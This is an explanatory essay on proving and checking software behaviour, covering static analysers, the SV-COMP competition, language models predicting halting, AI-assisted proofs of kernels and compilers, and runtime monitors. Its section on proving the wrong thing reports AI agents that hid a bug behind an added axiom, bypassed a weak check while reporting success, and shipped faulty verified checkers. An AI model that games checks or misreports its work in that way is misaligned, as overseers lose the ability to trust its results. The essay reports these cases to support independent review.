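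Goldwasser and colleagues count the procedure as successful if its answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not Eve tampered with the model, so it does not guarantee the right answer to every question. In some cases they can produce a whole clean model, and in others they clean one answer at a time, which can be much less work. Either method has to take less work than training a new model from scratch, or the tax authority might as well train a new one.

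The main restriction is that the defender must know roughly what type of rule the correct answers follow. Goldwasser and colleagues have methods for rules close to linear functions, polynomials or some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. They also show that no method can work without some assumption about the cases and their correct answers. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. Whether a tax return is fraudulent probably doesn't follow a rule as simple as a linear function of the numbers in it.

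## How do automatic analysers work despite the theorems?

Programmers routinely use tools that look for faults in code, although Rice's theorem rules out a tool that always judges correctly. An analyser for the filter rule can fail by passing a faulty controller, flagging a good one, or answering "unknown". Running for ever counts as "unknown", because somebody will eventually stop the analyser. The theorem implies that every analyser fails in at least one of these ways on some programs. Its designers can choose which, and can try to limit the failures mostly to programs that few people write.

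If the analyser returns "unknown", a regulator still has to decide whether to accept the controller, and risks either rejecting a good one or missing a fault.

### Calculating with ranges

In 1977 the computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot described abstract interpretation, a general way to build analysers that miss no faults. Such an analyser works through the program using simplified descriptions of the possible values instead of the values themselves. An interval, for example, describes a number by the lowest and highest values it might have.

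Suppose a sensor reading *x* is a whole number from 0 to 10, and the program looks up cell number 2*x* in an array of 21 cells, numbered 0 to 20. Reading beyond the end of an array is the type of mistake that caused Heartbleed. The analyser doubles both ends of the interval and finds that 2*x* lies between 0 and 20, so every look-up is safe. This one calculation covers all eleven possible readings, and it would take no longer if there were a billion.

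Now suppose the program divides by (*x* − *x*) + 1, which always equals 1. The analyser handles one operation at a time. For *x* − *x*, it uses only the fact that both numbers lie between 0 and 10, not that they are the same, so it calculates a range from −10 to 10. Adding 1 gives a range from −9 to 11. This includes 0, so the analyser falsely warns of a division by zero.

The same problem can arise with the filter rule. Suppose a controller switches the filter on if the speed is above zero and off otherwise. A simple analyser then merges the two cases and records only that the speed is between 0 and 200 and the filter is on or off. This description allows a speed of 50 with the filter off, so the analyser flags a controller that obeys the rule. A more detailed analyser could keep the two cases apart, but after 30 such decisions it might have about a billion cases to track.

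Loops need another simplification. Suppose a loop starts a counter at 0 and adds 1 as long as the counter is below 1,000. An analyser that followed it round by round would find the ranges 0 to 0, 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and so on, and with an endless loop it might never finish. So if the upper end is still growing after a few rounds, the analyser replaces the range with "0 or more", a step called widening. The analyser can then use the loop's condition to narrow the range again. The loop adds 1 only when the counter is below 1,000, so the counter never exceeds 1,000.

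Widening lets the analyser finish even when the program doesn't. The resulting range includes every value the program reaches, but may also include values it never reaches. For the controller that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the analyser would quickly find that the counter is 4 or more and that the test for two primes might fail. It would therefore flag the controller, and nobody yet knows whether that would be a false alarm.

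### Type checking

A type checker is a static analyser that many programmers use every day. A type describes a kind of value, such as "whole number" or "text". The checker works out the type of each expression and rejects programs that, for example, multiply a driver's name by a date.

Designers of type checkers tolerate some false alarms to keep the checkers fast. If a program multiplies the driver's name by 3 only when 2 + 2 = 5, the multiplication will never run, but a typical checker still rejects the program because it doesn't analyse whether that line can run. Programmers seldom mind, since they can delete the line.

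In a language with a sound type system, a program that passes the type check can't make a type error when it runs. C's type system is weaker, because a programmer can make the checker treat a value as another type. Even a sound check covers only the errors that the types describe. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program reported thruster data in pound-force seconds and another treated the data as newton seconds. A type checker would have seen both as ordinary numbers. Some languages let programmers include units in the types, so that the checker rejects such a mismatch.

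### Model checking

Model checking, which researchers in the United States and France developed in the early 1980s, lists the states that a finite machine can reach and looks for a bad one. Its main difficulty is state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a machine gains components or variables.

Bounded model checking, introduced in 1999, avoids some of this difficulty by ignoring long runs. To check a controller, the analyser might do the following:

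1. Choose a limit, such as 20 rounds of each loop.
2. Write out everything the program does within that limit as a list of conditions on its inputs and variables.
3. Add the condition that the filter goes off while the car is driving.
4. Give the list to a solver for the satisfiability problem.

If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, those values describe a run that breaks the rule, and an engineer can try it. If it proves that no such values exist, the controller can't break the rule within 20 rounds. Satisfiability is NP-hard, but modern solvers can often handle millions of conditions because problems from real programs tend to be much easier than the worst cases.

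The function that averages two 64-bit numbers has no loops, so the limit doesn't matter. A solver can find a pair whose sum is too large without trying all 2¹²⁸ pairs. If a programmer corrects the function to add half the difference to the smaller number, the solver can prove that the result always lies between the two inputs.

This method can miss faults in programs with loops. Pérez-Acle's countdown program can delay the forbidden operation past the limit of a bounded search, just as it can delay it past the end of any test. A technique called *k*-induction sometimes removes the limit. The analyser tries to show that the program obeys the rule for its first *k* steps, and that *k* good steps in a row always lead to another good one. If it can't show the second part, it reports "unknown".

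Other analysers start with a rough description of the program, as in abstract interpretation, and then check each alarm. Suppose the alarm is that the speed could be 50 with the filter off. A solver checks whether any real run follows the path that led to the alarm. If one does, the fault is real. Otherwise the analyser adds the missing detail, that the filter is on whenever the speed is above zero, and starts again. This approach can avoid both missed faults and false alarms, but the analyser may keep adding details forever.

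### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution, which dates from the 1970s, runs a program with symbols in place of its inputs. Suppose a controller reads a service code *c* and switches off the filter if *c* is 7319. The analyser splits the run in two at this decision, recording *c* = 7319 for one path and *c* ≠ 7319 for the other. The first path leads to a violation, so a solver looks for an input that meets that path's conditions and finds 7319.

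A fuzzer might need thousands of guesses to find the same code. But scrambling the code, as the dishonest manufacturer did, would defeat the solver too.

False alarms are rare because each reported fault comes with an input that anyone can try. But a program can have too many paths to explore them all. Each decision can double the number of paths, so a controller that tests 300 switches one after another may have 2³⁰⁰ of them. A loop whose length depends on the input can add paths without limit. The analyser therefore explores as many paths as it can in the time available and misses any fault on the others.

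### Airbus and Facebook

Astrée, which the Cousots and their colleagues developed in Paris, uses abstract interpretation to look for errors such as division by zero, reading outside an array and numbers too big for the space set aside for them. An error of the last kind destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket. In 2003 Astrée analysed the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, and raised no alarms. Because the analysis is sound for these errors, the lack of alarms proved that the software contained none of them, provided Astrée's assumptions about the inputs and the processor were correct.

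The software suited the analyser because it didn't request extra memory while running and its procedures didn't call themselves. Astrée's designers had also added special descriptions for the arithmetic that smooths sensor readings, where plain intervals would have caused false alarms. The proof didn't show that the software would steer the aircraft correctly.

Kroll and colleagues describe inspecting source code as a very limited way to predict a program's behaviour. That is fair for people reading code and for analysers applied to arbitrary programs. But an analyser that only inspected the A340's code established something that no feasible amount of testing could have.

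Facebook's analyser, Infer, has a different purpose. Facebook wanted it to find faults that programmers would fix, and accepted some missed faults and false alarms. Infer also has to keep up with apps that contain millions of lines of code and change many times a day, so it summarises each procedure separately and can reuse the summaries when other parts of the app change.

Infer's developers reported in 2019 that timing greatly affected how many of the reported faults programmers fixed. When they ran Infer overnight and gave programmers a list of possible faults, the programmers fixed almost none. When the same analysis was used to comment on a change while the programmer was still working on it, programmers fixed about 70 per cent of the reported faults.

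### Half the points

The Competition on Software Verification, or SV-COMP, has compared analysers since 2012. Each task is a program and a property, and an analyser has 15 minutes of processor time to decide whether the program has the property. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, describe the latest round, which tested 61 analysers for C on 36,402 tasks. The scoring treats a missed fault as twice as bad as a false alarm:

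| Analyser's answer | Program has the property | Program lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| "Has it" | +2 | −32 |
| "Lacks it" | −16 | +1 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

An analyser rarely gains by guessing under these rules. If it answers "has it" and is right with probability *p*, its average score is 2*p* − 32(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 32/34, or about 94 per cent. The threshold for "lacks it" is the same, at 16/17.

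In many categories, a right answer earns points only if the analyser also supplies a *witness*, a type of certificate that a separate program must confirm. For a fault, the witness describes a run that leads to it. For a correct program, it might state a helpful fact, for example that a counter always stays between 0 and 1,000. The checking program has 90 seconds to confirm a fault and five minutes to confirm a proof of correctness.

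UAutomizer, from the University of Freiburg, won SV-COMP (2026) overall with 31,472 of a possible 60,609 points, followed by CPAchecker and Symbiotic. The competition weights its categories, so this doesn't mean that UAutomizer solved half the tasks, but even the best general analyser left a lot undecided. Results varied widely by subject. PROTON scored 90 per cent of the available points for deciding whether programs stop. On software taken from real systems, such as Linux device drivers, the winner scored only 38 per cent.

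The separate rankings for proofs and faults reflect the choices of the tools' designers. Symbiotic, which uses symbolic execution, came first at finding faults. Goblint, which uses abstract interpretation, came second at proving programs correct. Its score for proofs, 22,673 points, was also its overall score, so it gained no points from reporting faults.

The organisers also ran an old entry based on Infer. It scored −104,028 on one group of 6,789 programs that all had the required property. Only false alarms lose points on such programs, at 16 each, so it must have raised at least 6,502. The task was to determine whether any run could reach a marked line of code, which isn't what Facebook built Infer to do. The score is therefore a poor measure of Infer's value to programmers, but it does count against using Infer to certify controllers.

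### Language models on the halting question

A language model can also read a program and predict whether it stops. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 competition, using the competition's scoring. About two thirds of the programs stop on every input, and the rest run for ever on at least one.

The models' answers vary between attempts, so the researchers collected 20 answers for each program and drew ten at random. If the ten disagreed about whether the program stops, the researchers recorded "unknown". With this rule, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, behind only PROTON, that year's winner. The rule greatly improved weaker models' scores. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, rose from 225 with single answers to 2,895, and GPT-4o rose from −5,145 to 546.

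These results don't contradict Turing's theorem, because the models can output "unknown" or a wrong answer. The models weren't official competition entries, and running a large model many times generally costs more than running an ordinary analyser.

The models had more trouble proving their answers. To show that a program can run for ever, a model had to supply a witness describing a path through the code that leads into an endless cycle. In one of the programs, a number starts between −5 and 5 and eventually reaches 0, after which the loop never ends. Among the programs that the models correctly said could run for ever, GPT-5 supplied a valid witness for 41.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 40.7 per cent. Most of the rejected witnesses were in the right format but didn't describe a real endless run.

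The competition's format for witnesses may be part of the problem. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid witness in 80 per cent of its attempts. When it only had to state which inputs make the program run for ever, such as "*x* is negative and *y* is zero", it was right in 87 per cent. On 40 programs with harder arithmetic, that second figure fell to 77 per cent. Sultan and colleagues also used only one checking program, while the competition uses several, so another checker might have accepted some of the witnesses it rejected.

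A verdict that a program always stops earned two points without proof. Even PROTON sometimes relies on what the researchers call high-confidence checks for these verdicts. The models' scores would therefore be less useful to a regulator who needs evidence than to a programmer who only wants a warning about a likely endless loop. A model's correct answers can still help, because another analyser can try to prove them.

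GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to what language models can do now. The scores fell as programs became longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that do several things at once. Renaming the variables and functions made no difference, which suggests that the models weren't relying only on programs memorized in training.

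### The PHP audits

In August 2026 the security firm Calif used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to audit the source code of PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of most websites. The audit revealed a serious fault in how PHP handles memory. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found this fault and a second one a few weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Either fault could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PHP released emergency fixes for both on 21 October.

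Calif used only generally available models and thought that its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. It also warned that no model could yet find every bug from simple prompts.

Statisticians can use the overlap between two audits to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose one audit finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second audit found half of the first one's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 30 in total. The two audits found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. But this estimate assumes that the audits are independent. Calif and Wiz both used GPT-5.6 Sol, and two audits with the same model may well miss the same faults, in which case the estimate would be too low.

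On 23 October, two days after the emergency fixes, PHP announced a third flaw that could let an attacker run code. According to *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026), the flaw required such an unusual combination of settings that PHP left the repair for its next routine release. In November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

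## How are programs built so that their behaviour can be proved?

The PHP audits looked for faults in code that programmers had written without planning to prove anything about it. Proof is easier for a manufacturer that hasn't yet written its engine controller. Turing and Rice ruled out a method that judges every program correctly, but the manufacturer has to prove something about only one program, and it can choose how to write that program. It can avoid code that is hard to analyse, use a language that makes some faults impossible, and record why the controller works while its programmers still remember.

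### Languages that leave things out

Some programming languages avoid the halting problem by allowing only programs that always stop. In these languages, a loop may repeat only a number of times fixed before it starts, and a procedure may call itself only on a smaller piece of its input, such as a list with its first item removed. An engine controller has to keep running, but a programmer can write a single cycle in such a language and use a simple outer loop to repeat it.

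These languages always leave out some programs that stop. Suppose a computer lists every program in the language that takes a number and returns one, as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. A programmer could write a program that takes a number *n*, runs Pₙ on *n* and adds 1 to the result. It always stops, because every Pₙ does. But it differs from P₁ on input 1, from P₂ on input 2 and so on, so it isn't on the list.

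Other questions about behaviour remain undecidable. The controller that simulates a program M for *n* steps when it receives service code *n* handles every code in a limited time, so a programmer could write it in such a language. But a tool that could always determine whether this controller obeys the filter rule could also determine whether M stops.

The proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, has a language of this kind, and its proofs depend on it. In Coq a proof is a program, and the statement it proves is the program's type. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) show that if somebody turns off the check that programs stop, a four-line file can define a procedure that calls itself for ever, give it any type, and use it to prove "false".

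Memory-safe languages prevent a program from using memory it shouldn't. Java and Python check each array look-up while the program runs, so an attempt to read past the end of a message, as in Heartbleed, causes an error instead of returning passwords. Rust also does many checks before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and the compiler rejects a program if one part could change data while another part is using it. Programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to escape these rules, but then they have to justify it themselves. Memory safety doesn't guarantee that a program does its job, so a memory-safe controller can still switch off the filter.

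The Linux kernel has a system called eBPF for loading small programs into it, for example to filter network traffic. A fault in one of them could crash the whole computer, so a verifier examines each program before it runs. The verifier follows the paths through the program and tracks the range of values each number can take, as in abstract interpretation. It rejects the program if it can't establish that the program finishes and uses only permitted memory, or if it hasn't cleared the program after examining a million instructions.

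The verifier thus rejects a program whenever the result is "unknown". Programmers complain about having to rewrite correct programs until the verifier accepts them, but they can usually do it. The verifier has also had bugs. In 2020 a security researcher showed that it miscalculated the ranges of some 32-bit numbers, which let an ordinary user load a harmful program and take control of the machine.

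### A proof about a loop

To prove more than a language guarantees, programmers add statements about what is true at particular points in the program. This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, where *n* is 0 or more:

1. Set *total* to 0 and *i* to 0.
2. While *i* is less than *n*, add 1 to *i*, then add *i* to *total*.
3. Return *total*.

The specification is that it returns *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A test with *n* = 10 gives 55, which is right, but there are infinitely many other values of *n*. The proof covers them all with a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. The invariant here is

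*total* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2, and *i* ≤ *n*.

Before the loop starts, *i* and *total* are both 0, so the invariant is true. Suppose it is true before some round. The round takes place only if *i* is less than *n*, so *i* + 1 is at most *n*. The new total is *i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1), which equals (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2. This is the same formula with *i* + 1 in place of *i*, so the invariant is still true after the round. The loop ends only when *i* is no longer less than *n*. Since *i* is also at most *n*, it must equal *n*, and the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The loop does end, because *n* − *i* falls by 1 in each round and can't fall below 0.

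Without the second half of the invariant, the formula for the total would still hold after every round, but at the end we would know only that *i* is at least *n*.

The proof also assumes that *total* can be as large as necessary. If the computer stores it in 64 bits, the sum no longer fits once *n* passes about 6.07 billion. This is the same fault as in the averaging function. A tool that models 64-bit arithmetic would reject the proof until the programmer put a limit on *n*.

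Checking such a proof is routine, and languages such as Dafny automate most of it. Finding the invariant is the hard part. No algorithm can find one for every correct loop, but the programmer usually has a rough idea of it, since it is why she expected the loop to work.

### A kernel and a compiler

An operating system's kernel controls other programs' access to memory, so a fault in it can undermine all of them. In 2009 researchers in Sydney finished proving that the C code of a small kernel called seL4 meets its specification. They specified what each kernel operation should do, then used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that every step the code can take corresponds to a step the specification allows. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes and every request to it finishes.

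The researchers designed the kernel with the proof in mind. It handles most requests from start to finish without interruption, so the proof doesn't have to consider an interruption at every instruction. It leaves device drivers to other programs, and its C code avoids features that are hard to reason about, such as jumps to arbitrary lines.

Even so, the proof was a huge job. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, it covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines. The whole project, including research and new tools, took about 25 person-years, of which the proof took about 20. Early users and other programmers had found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification then uncovered another 144. Later changes also took a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify.

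The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, despite hundreds of tests for every change and more than a decade of use. This claim is the project's own, but it is easier to believe because the project also admits to small defects in every category it left unverified, including the start-up code and the assumptions about compilers and hardware.

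A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can turn a correct controller into one that breaks the rule. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France built CompCert, a compiler for C, and used Coq to prove that when it successfully translates a program that does nothing the C language leaves undefined, the translation behaves like the original. By 2009 this had taken about three person-years.

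Researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Over three years they reported 325 bugs and found some in every compiler. CompCert mistranslated some programs, but the errors came from parts that the proof didn't cover. Leroy then extended the proof to more of the compiler. After that, Csmith found no more wrong translations in about six years of processor time.

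CompCert is now used outside research. In March 2026, its developers announced that it had qualified for use with a computer on ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. Engineers also use it for TELEPERM XS, a control platform for nuclear safety systems. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) explains that these engineers strictly avoid any CompCert extension that lacks a proof.

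### Letting the supplier find the proof

A regulator can benefit from proofs without writing any. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee, of Carnegie Mellon University, proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys the user's rules. For engine controllers it might work like this:

1. The regulator publishes the filter rule in a precise form, along with a program that checks proofs.
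2. The manufacturer finds a proof that its controller obeys the rule and submits both.
3. The regulator runs the checker and refuses the controller if the proof is missing or wrong.

The proof serves as a certificate, so the regulator has to trust the checker, the rule and the description of how the processor works, but not the manufacturer or the tools that found the proof. If somebody later tampers with the controller, the old proof will fail the check unless the altered version still obeys the rule. In the example of the sum from 1 to *n*, the supplier would need to send little more than the invariant.

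Necula and Lee tried proof-carrying code on filters for network traffic, which programmers now often write for eBPF. The eBPF verifier must establish quickly, without help, that each program is safe, so it rejects many correct programs. With proof-carrying code, the supplier can spend a month finding a proof of safety and then send it with the program.

Proof-carrying code also protects against the dishonest manufacturer that hid a fault behind a scrambled service code. The regulator couldn't find the fault, but it no longer needs to. A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, and there is no valid proof that the faulty controller obeys the rule. An honest manufacturer may occasionally write a controller that obeys the rule but be unable to prove it. It then has to write a different one, which is inconvenient but usually possible.

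### What AI has changed

Few companies will pay for 20 person-years of proof to cover 7,500 lines of code. Language models have quickly reduced this cost. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof that it met the specification. The models usually had five attempts and saw the error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, which adds proofs to Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while proofs in Lean must spell out more of it.

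Models have improved faster at an easier task, in which they are given a program and only have to add the invariants and other hints that Dafny needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Opus originally scored 68 per cent on a set of 782 such programs. About a year later, Bursuc and colleagues reported 96 per cent.

*Vero* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build whole collections of verified software, and it gives credit only when an agent proves every required property. If an agent proves 99 of a program's 100 required properties, the last proof may be missing because the program violates that property, so a high partial score can hide a serious failure.

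In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), Kan, Kan and Ertel list eight earlier systems for writing Coq proofs, which proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 one lemma (a small theorem used to prove larger ones) at a time. Whenever Coq rejected a proof, the model received the error message and could try again, up to thirty times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. It also proved all 217 from RustBelt, a project that had shown that the unsafe code in Rust's standard library doesn't endanger the programs that use it.

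People had already proved these Coq lemmas and published the proofs, so the model may have seen many of them in training. People had also chosen which lemmas to prove, which is a large part of writing a long proof.

A project at MIT is better evidence, because no earlier proof existed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel that was not designed with proof in mind. Their main theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem allows for eight processor cores running at once and for a power cut at any moment. It applies to the exact bytes that the compiler produced, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

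| | Code covered | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years |
| CompCert (2009) | about 5,900 lines of Coq | about 32,000 lines | about 3 person-years, including the compiler |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly code | 1.6 million lines | 102 days, with AI agents |

The comparison somewhat overstates what the agents achieved. The seL4 team had to develop many of its tools, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on Iris. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also guided the agents closely, with prompts about three times as long as their paper. On the file system, the agents tried to reason about the raw contents of the disk and made no progress until the researchers made them introduce concepts such as a directory. The xv6 theorem also contains only "never" properties, so a computer that printed nothing would satisfy it, whereas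 the seL4 proof shows that every request to the kernel finishes.

But the saving is still very large, and it extends to maintenance. Any change to xv6 altered the compiled bytes and broke proofs across the project, and each time an agent repaired them within several hours. The work also exposed 11 bugs in xv6. One made the search program grep silently stop at any line of 1,023 bytes or more. Another could mark an unused process slot as "killed", so that the next process to use the slot terminated immediately.

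AI systems have also written long, difficult proofs in mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues report that Seed-Prover, an AI system for formal proofs, and a companion geometry program together solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026, AI systems were writing Lean proofs of major theorems.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make undecidable questions decidable. An AI system that searches for proofs, combined with a checker, is still one of Pérez-Acle's rulebooks, so it will fail to prove that some compliant programs comply, however long it searches.

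### Proving the wrong thing

A sorting program should return the same items it was given, in order. If the specification says only that the result must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a short proof can show this. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications in their benchmark that had such trivial solutions. Some of these specifications were flawed because a language model had translated them incorrectly, others because people had left something out.

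AI agents can also change the problem they are given. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked one to verify the procedure that allocates space for new files, it missed a bug that made the proof impossible. It altered xv6's code and added an axiom that hid the bug. Coq accepts axioms without proof, so the researchers use a program that continually lists the axioms the main theorem depends on.

Late in the project, the researchers discovered another mistake, this one without a suspicious axiom. The theorem about power cuts assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh disk, as if it had never stored anything, so the theorem was true but useless. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it and found out only when they asked whether the work was finished.

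Other projects have had similar trouble. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. The proofs failed to catch an encoder that worked for only one choice of settings and a faulty routine for deriving cryptographic keys. One agent bypassed a weak check and reported success. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote verified programs to check the answers of automatic solvers. Several had faults that the agents' own tests missed, including a verified checker that could still print the wrong verdict. One test compared no files because the file names were wrong. Independent reviews and tests exposed the faults, so anyone who commissions a proof from an AI agent should also have somebody else examine what it proves.

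Examining the specification is easier than examining the program. The original seL4 specification was about a third as long as the C code and used simpler concepts. The seL4 developers still test verified code, because a test can reveal that the specification doesn't describe what they wanted.

### The trusted base

A proof can also fail to protect anyone if there is a fault in its *trusted base*, which is everything the proof relies on. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, this base includes the formal descriptions of parts such as the processor, the parts that have no formal description, and the tools that check the proof.

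A bug in the proof checker could make every proof worthless. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, including one that let anybody prove "false" using a type with more than 255 alternatives. They think an honest programmer is very unlikely to hit such a bug and not notice. A regulator should be more cautious, because a dishonest manufacturer could look for one deliberately, as could an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof. Checking the proof again with a separate, smaller checker makes such bugs harder to exploit.

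Monniaux and Boulmé found that none of the known bugs in CompCert were in its verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which prints the processor's instructions as text and has not been proved correct. These bugs came from ordinary mistakes, such as writing the parts of an instruction in the wrong order, and testing every instruction would probably have caught them.

The description of the hardware can be wrong too. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official formal model of the RISC-V processor and found a bug in it that let one core accidentally restore another's memory access just after the kernel had withdrawn it. They also tested their model by running short programs on a real circuit board and two simulated computers and checking that the model allowed every result they saw, but such tests can't prove that it is correct.

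seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof takes to be correct. It also assumes that no device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel's memory without going through the processor. The proof that programs can't read each other's secrets doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing. And if a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, the theorem no longer applies.

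Suppose the manufacturer of an engine controller proves that the filter stays on whenever the speed reading is above zero. If the sensor sticks at zero, the controller can switch off the filter on the motorway without contradicting the proof. An engineer could add a second sensor and prove that the filter stays on if either reading is above zero. The filter would then stay on while the car is moving unless both sensors stuck at zero, and only tests of the sensors can show how often that happens.

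## What can be checked when the program itself cannot be verified?

Most software in use comes without a proof of correctness, and most people who rely on it can't rebuild it. They may still be able to check each answer it gives or block harmful actions. Neither requires establishing what the program would do on inputs it never receives.

### Checking a multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns by the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications, because each of the *n*² entries in the result is a sum of *n* products. Suppose a customer pays a company to multiply two such matrices, A and B, and the company returns C as the answer. The customer could check C by repeating the multiplication, but then hiring the company would have saved no work.

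As *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) recounts, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster check in 1977:

1. Toss a coin *n* times to make a list *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *r*.
4. Reject C if the two final lists differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a list means multiplying each row by the list, entry by entry, and adding up that row's products. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the company returns a C with 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (1, 1), step 2 gives (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94), so the customer rejects C. If *r* is (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43) and the customer doesn't notice the error. The check misses this error exactly when the second coin gives 0, which happens half the time.

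*A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) proves that any wrong C passes one round with probability at most one half. If an entry in column *j* is wrong, then switching the *j*th coin from 0 to 1 while the other coins stay fixed changes the gap between the two final lists in that entry's row. The gap can therefore be zero for at most one of the coin's two outcomes.

A correct C always passes, while a wrong one has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) chance of passing all 20 rounds when each uses fresh coin flips. Each round takes about 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 10,000, twenty rounds take about 6 billion, compared with a trillion to compute the whole product.

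The company must not be able to predict the coin flips, because it could then put its errors in columns that *r* ignores. Another method adds fixed checksums to the rows and columns. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that infinitely many patterns of errors satisfy those checksums and escape detection.

*Maverick* (2026), which is about outsourcing the work of language models, explains that the check takes as much computation as the job itself when the job is to multiply a matrix by a single list. A customer who uses the same matrix many times can do part of the check once and reuse the result, as long as *r* stays secret.

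### Answers that come with evidence

Freivalds' test needs nothing from the company except C. A *certifying algorithm* makes checking easier by returning evidence with each answer.

For example, a program that looks for the largest number dividing both 1,071 and 462 might return 21. Anyone can confirm that 21 divides both, but a larger number might do so too. A certifying program also returns the numbers −3 and 7, because

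(−3 × 1,071) + (7 × 462) = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 21, and so no common divisor can be larger than 21.

For some questions, a program can give good evidence for its answer, whether that answer is yes or no. Suppose a teacher wants to seat a class at two tables so that no two enemies share a table. The program can return a seating plan if one exists, and otherwise a ring of an odd number of pupils, each an enemy of the next. Pupils around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible with an odd number.

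The satisfiability problem asks whether any setting of true/false variables meets a given set of conditions. Most computer scientists believe that when no setting does, there isn't always short evidence to show it.

Checking an answer also requires an exact definition of a right answer, so it doesn't help with a forecast for 2060. And checking can detect a wrong answer but doesn't provide a right one. That is enough for a customer who has time to hire someone else to redo a matrix multiplication, but not for a pilot who needs a right answer immediately after the flight computer returns a wrong one.

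### Stopping a program in time

An action that does immediate harm has to be checked before it takes effect. A *monitor* runs alongside a program and intervenes when the program is about to break a rule. For the filter rule, a small monitor could sit between the controller and the exhaust filter and block any command to switch off the filter while the speed is above zero. It would work on the controller that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and on the one with a scrambled service code, without anyone having to settle the conjecture or find the code.

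A *sandbox* is a restricted environment that keeps a running program's forbidden actions from reaching the outside world. By Pérez-Acle's budget theorem, an advance check that is always right can't be much faster, in the worst case, than running the program in a sandbox.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program's steps and can only stop it can enforce only "never" properties. Such a monitor has a record of the run so far but not of its future. It has to reject a bad stretch at once, even if a later step might have put things right, because the program may end before that step. It also has to act after a finite time. Only "never" properties fit these conditions, because each violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it.

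A monitor therefore can't enforce the service rule, that the controller must eventually answer every request. Setting a maximum waiting time turns the rule into a "never" property, but Schneider notes that monitors can't enforce all of those either. For example, a monitor can stop a controller that hasn't answered within ten seconds, but the mechanic still won't have an answer.

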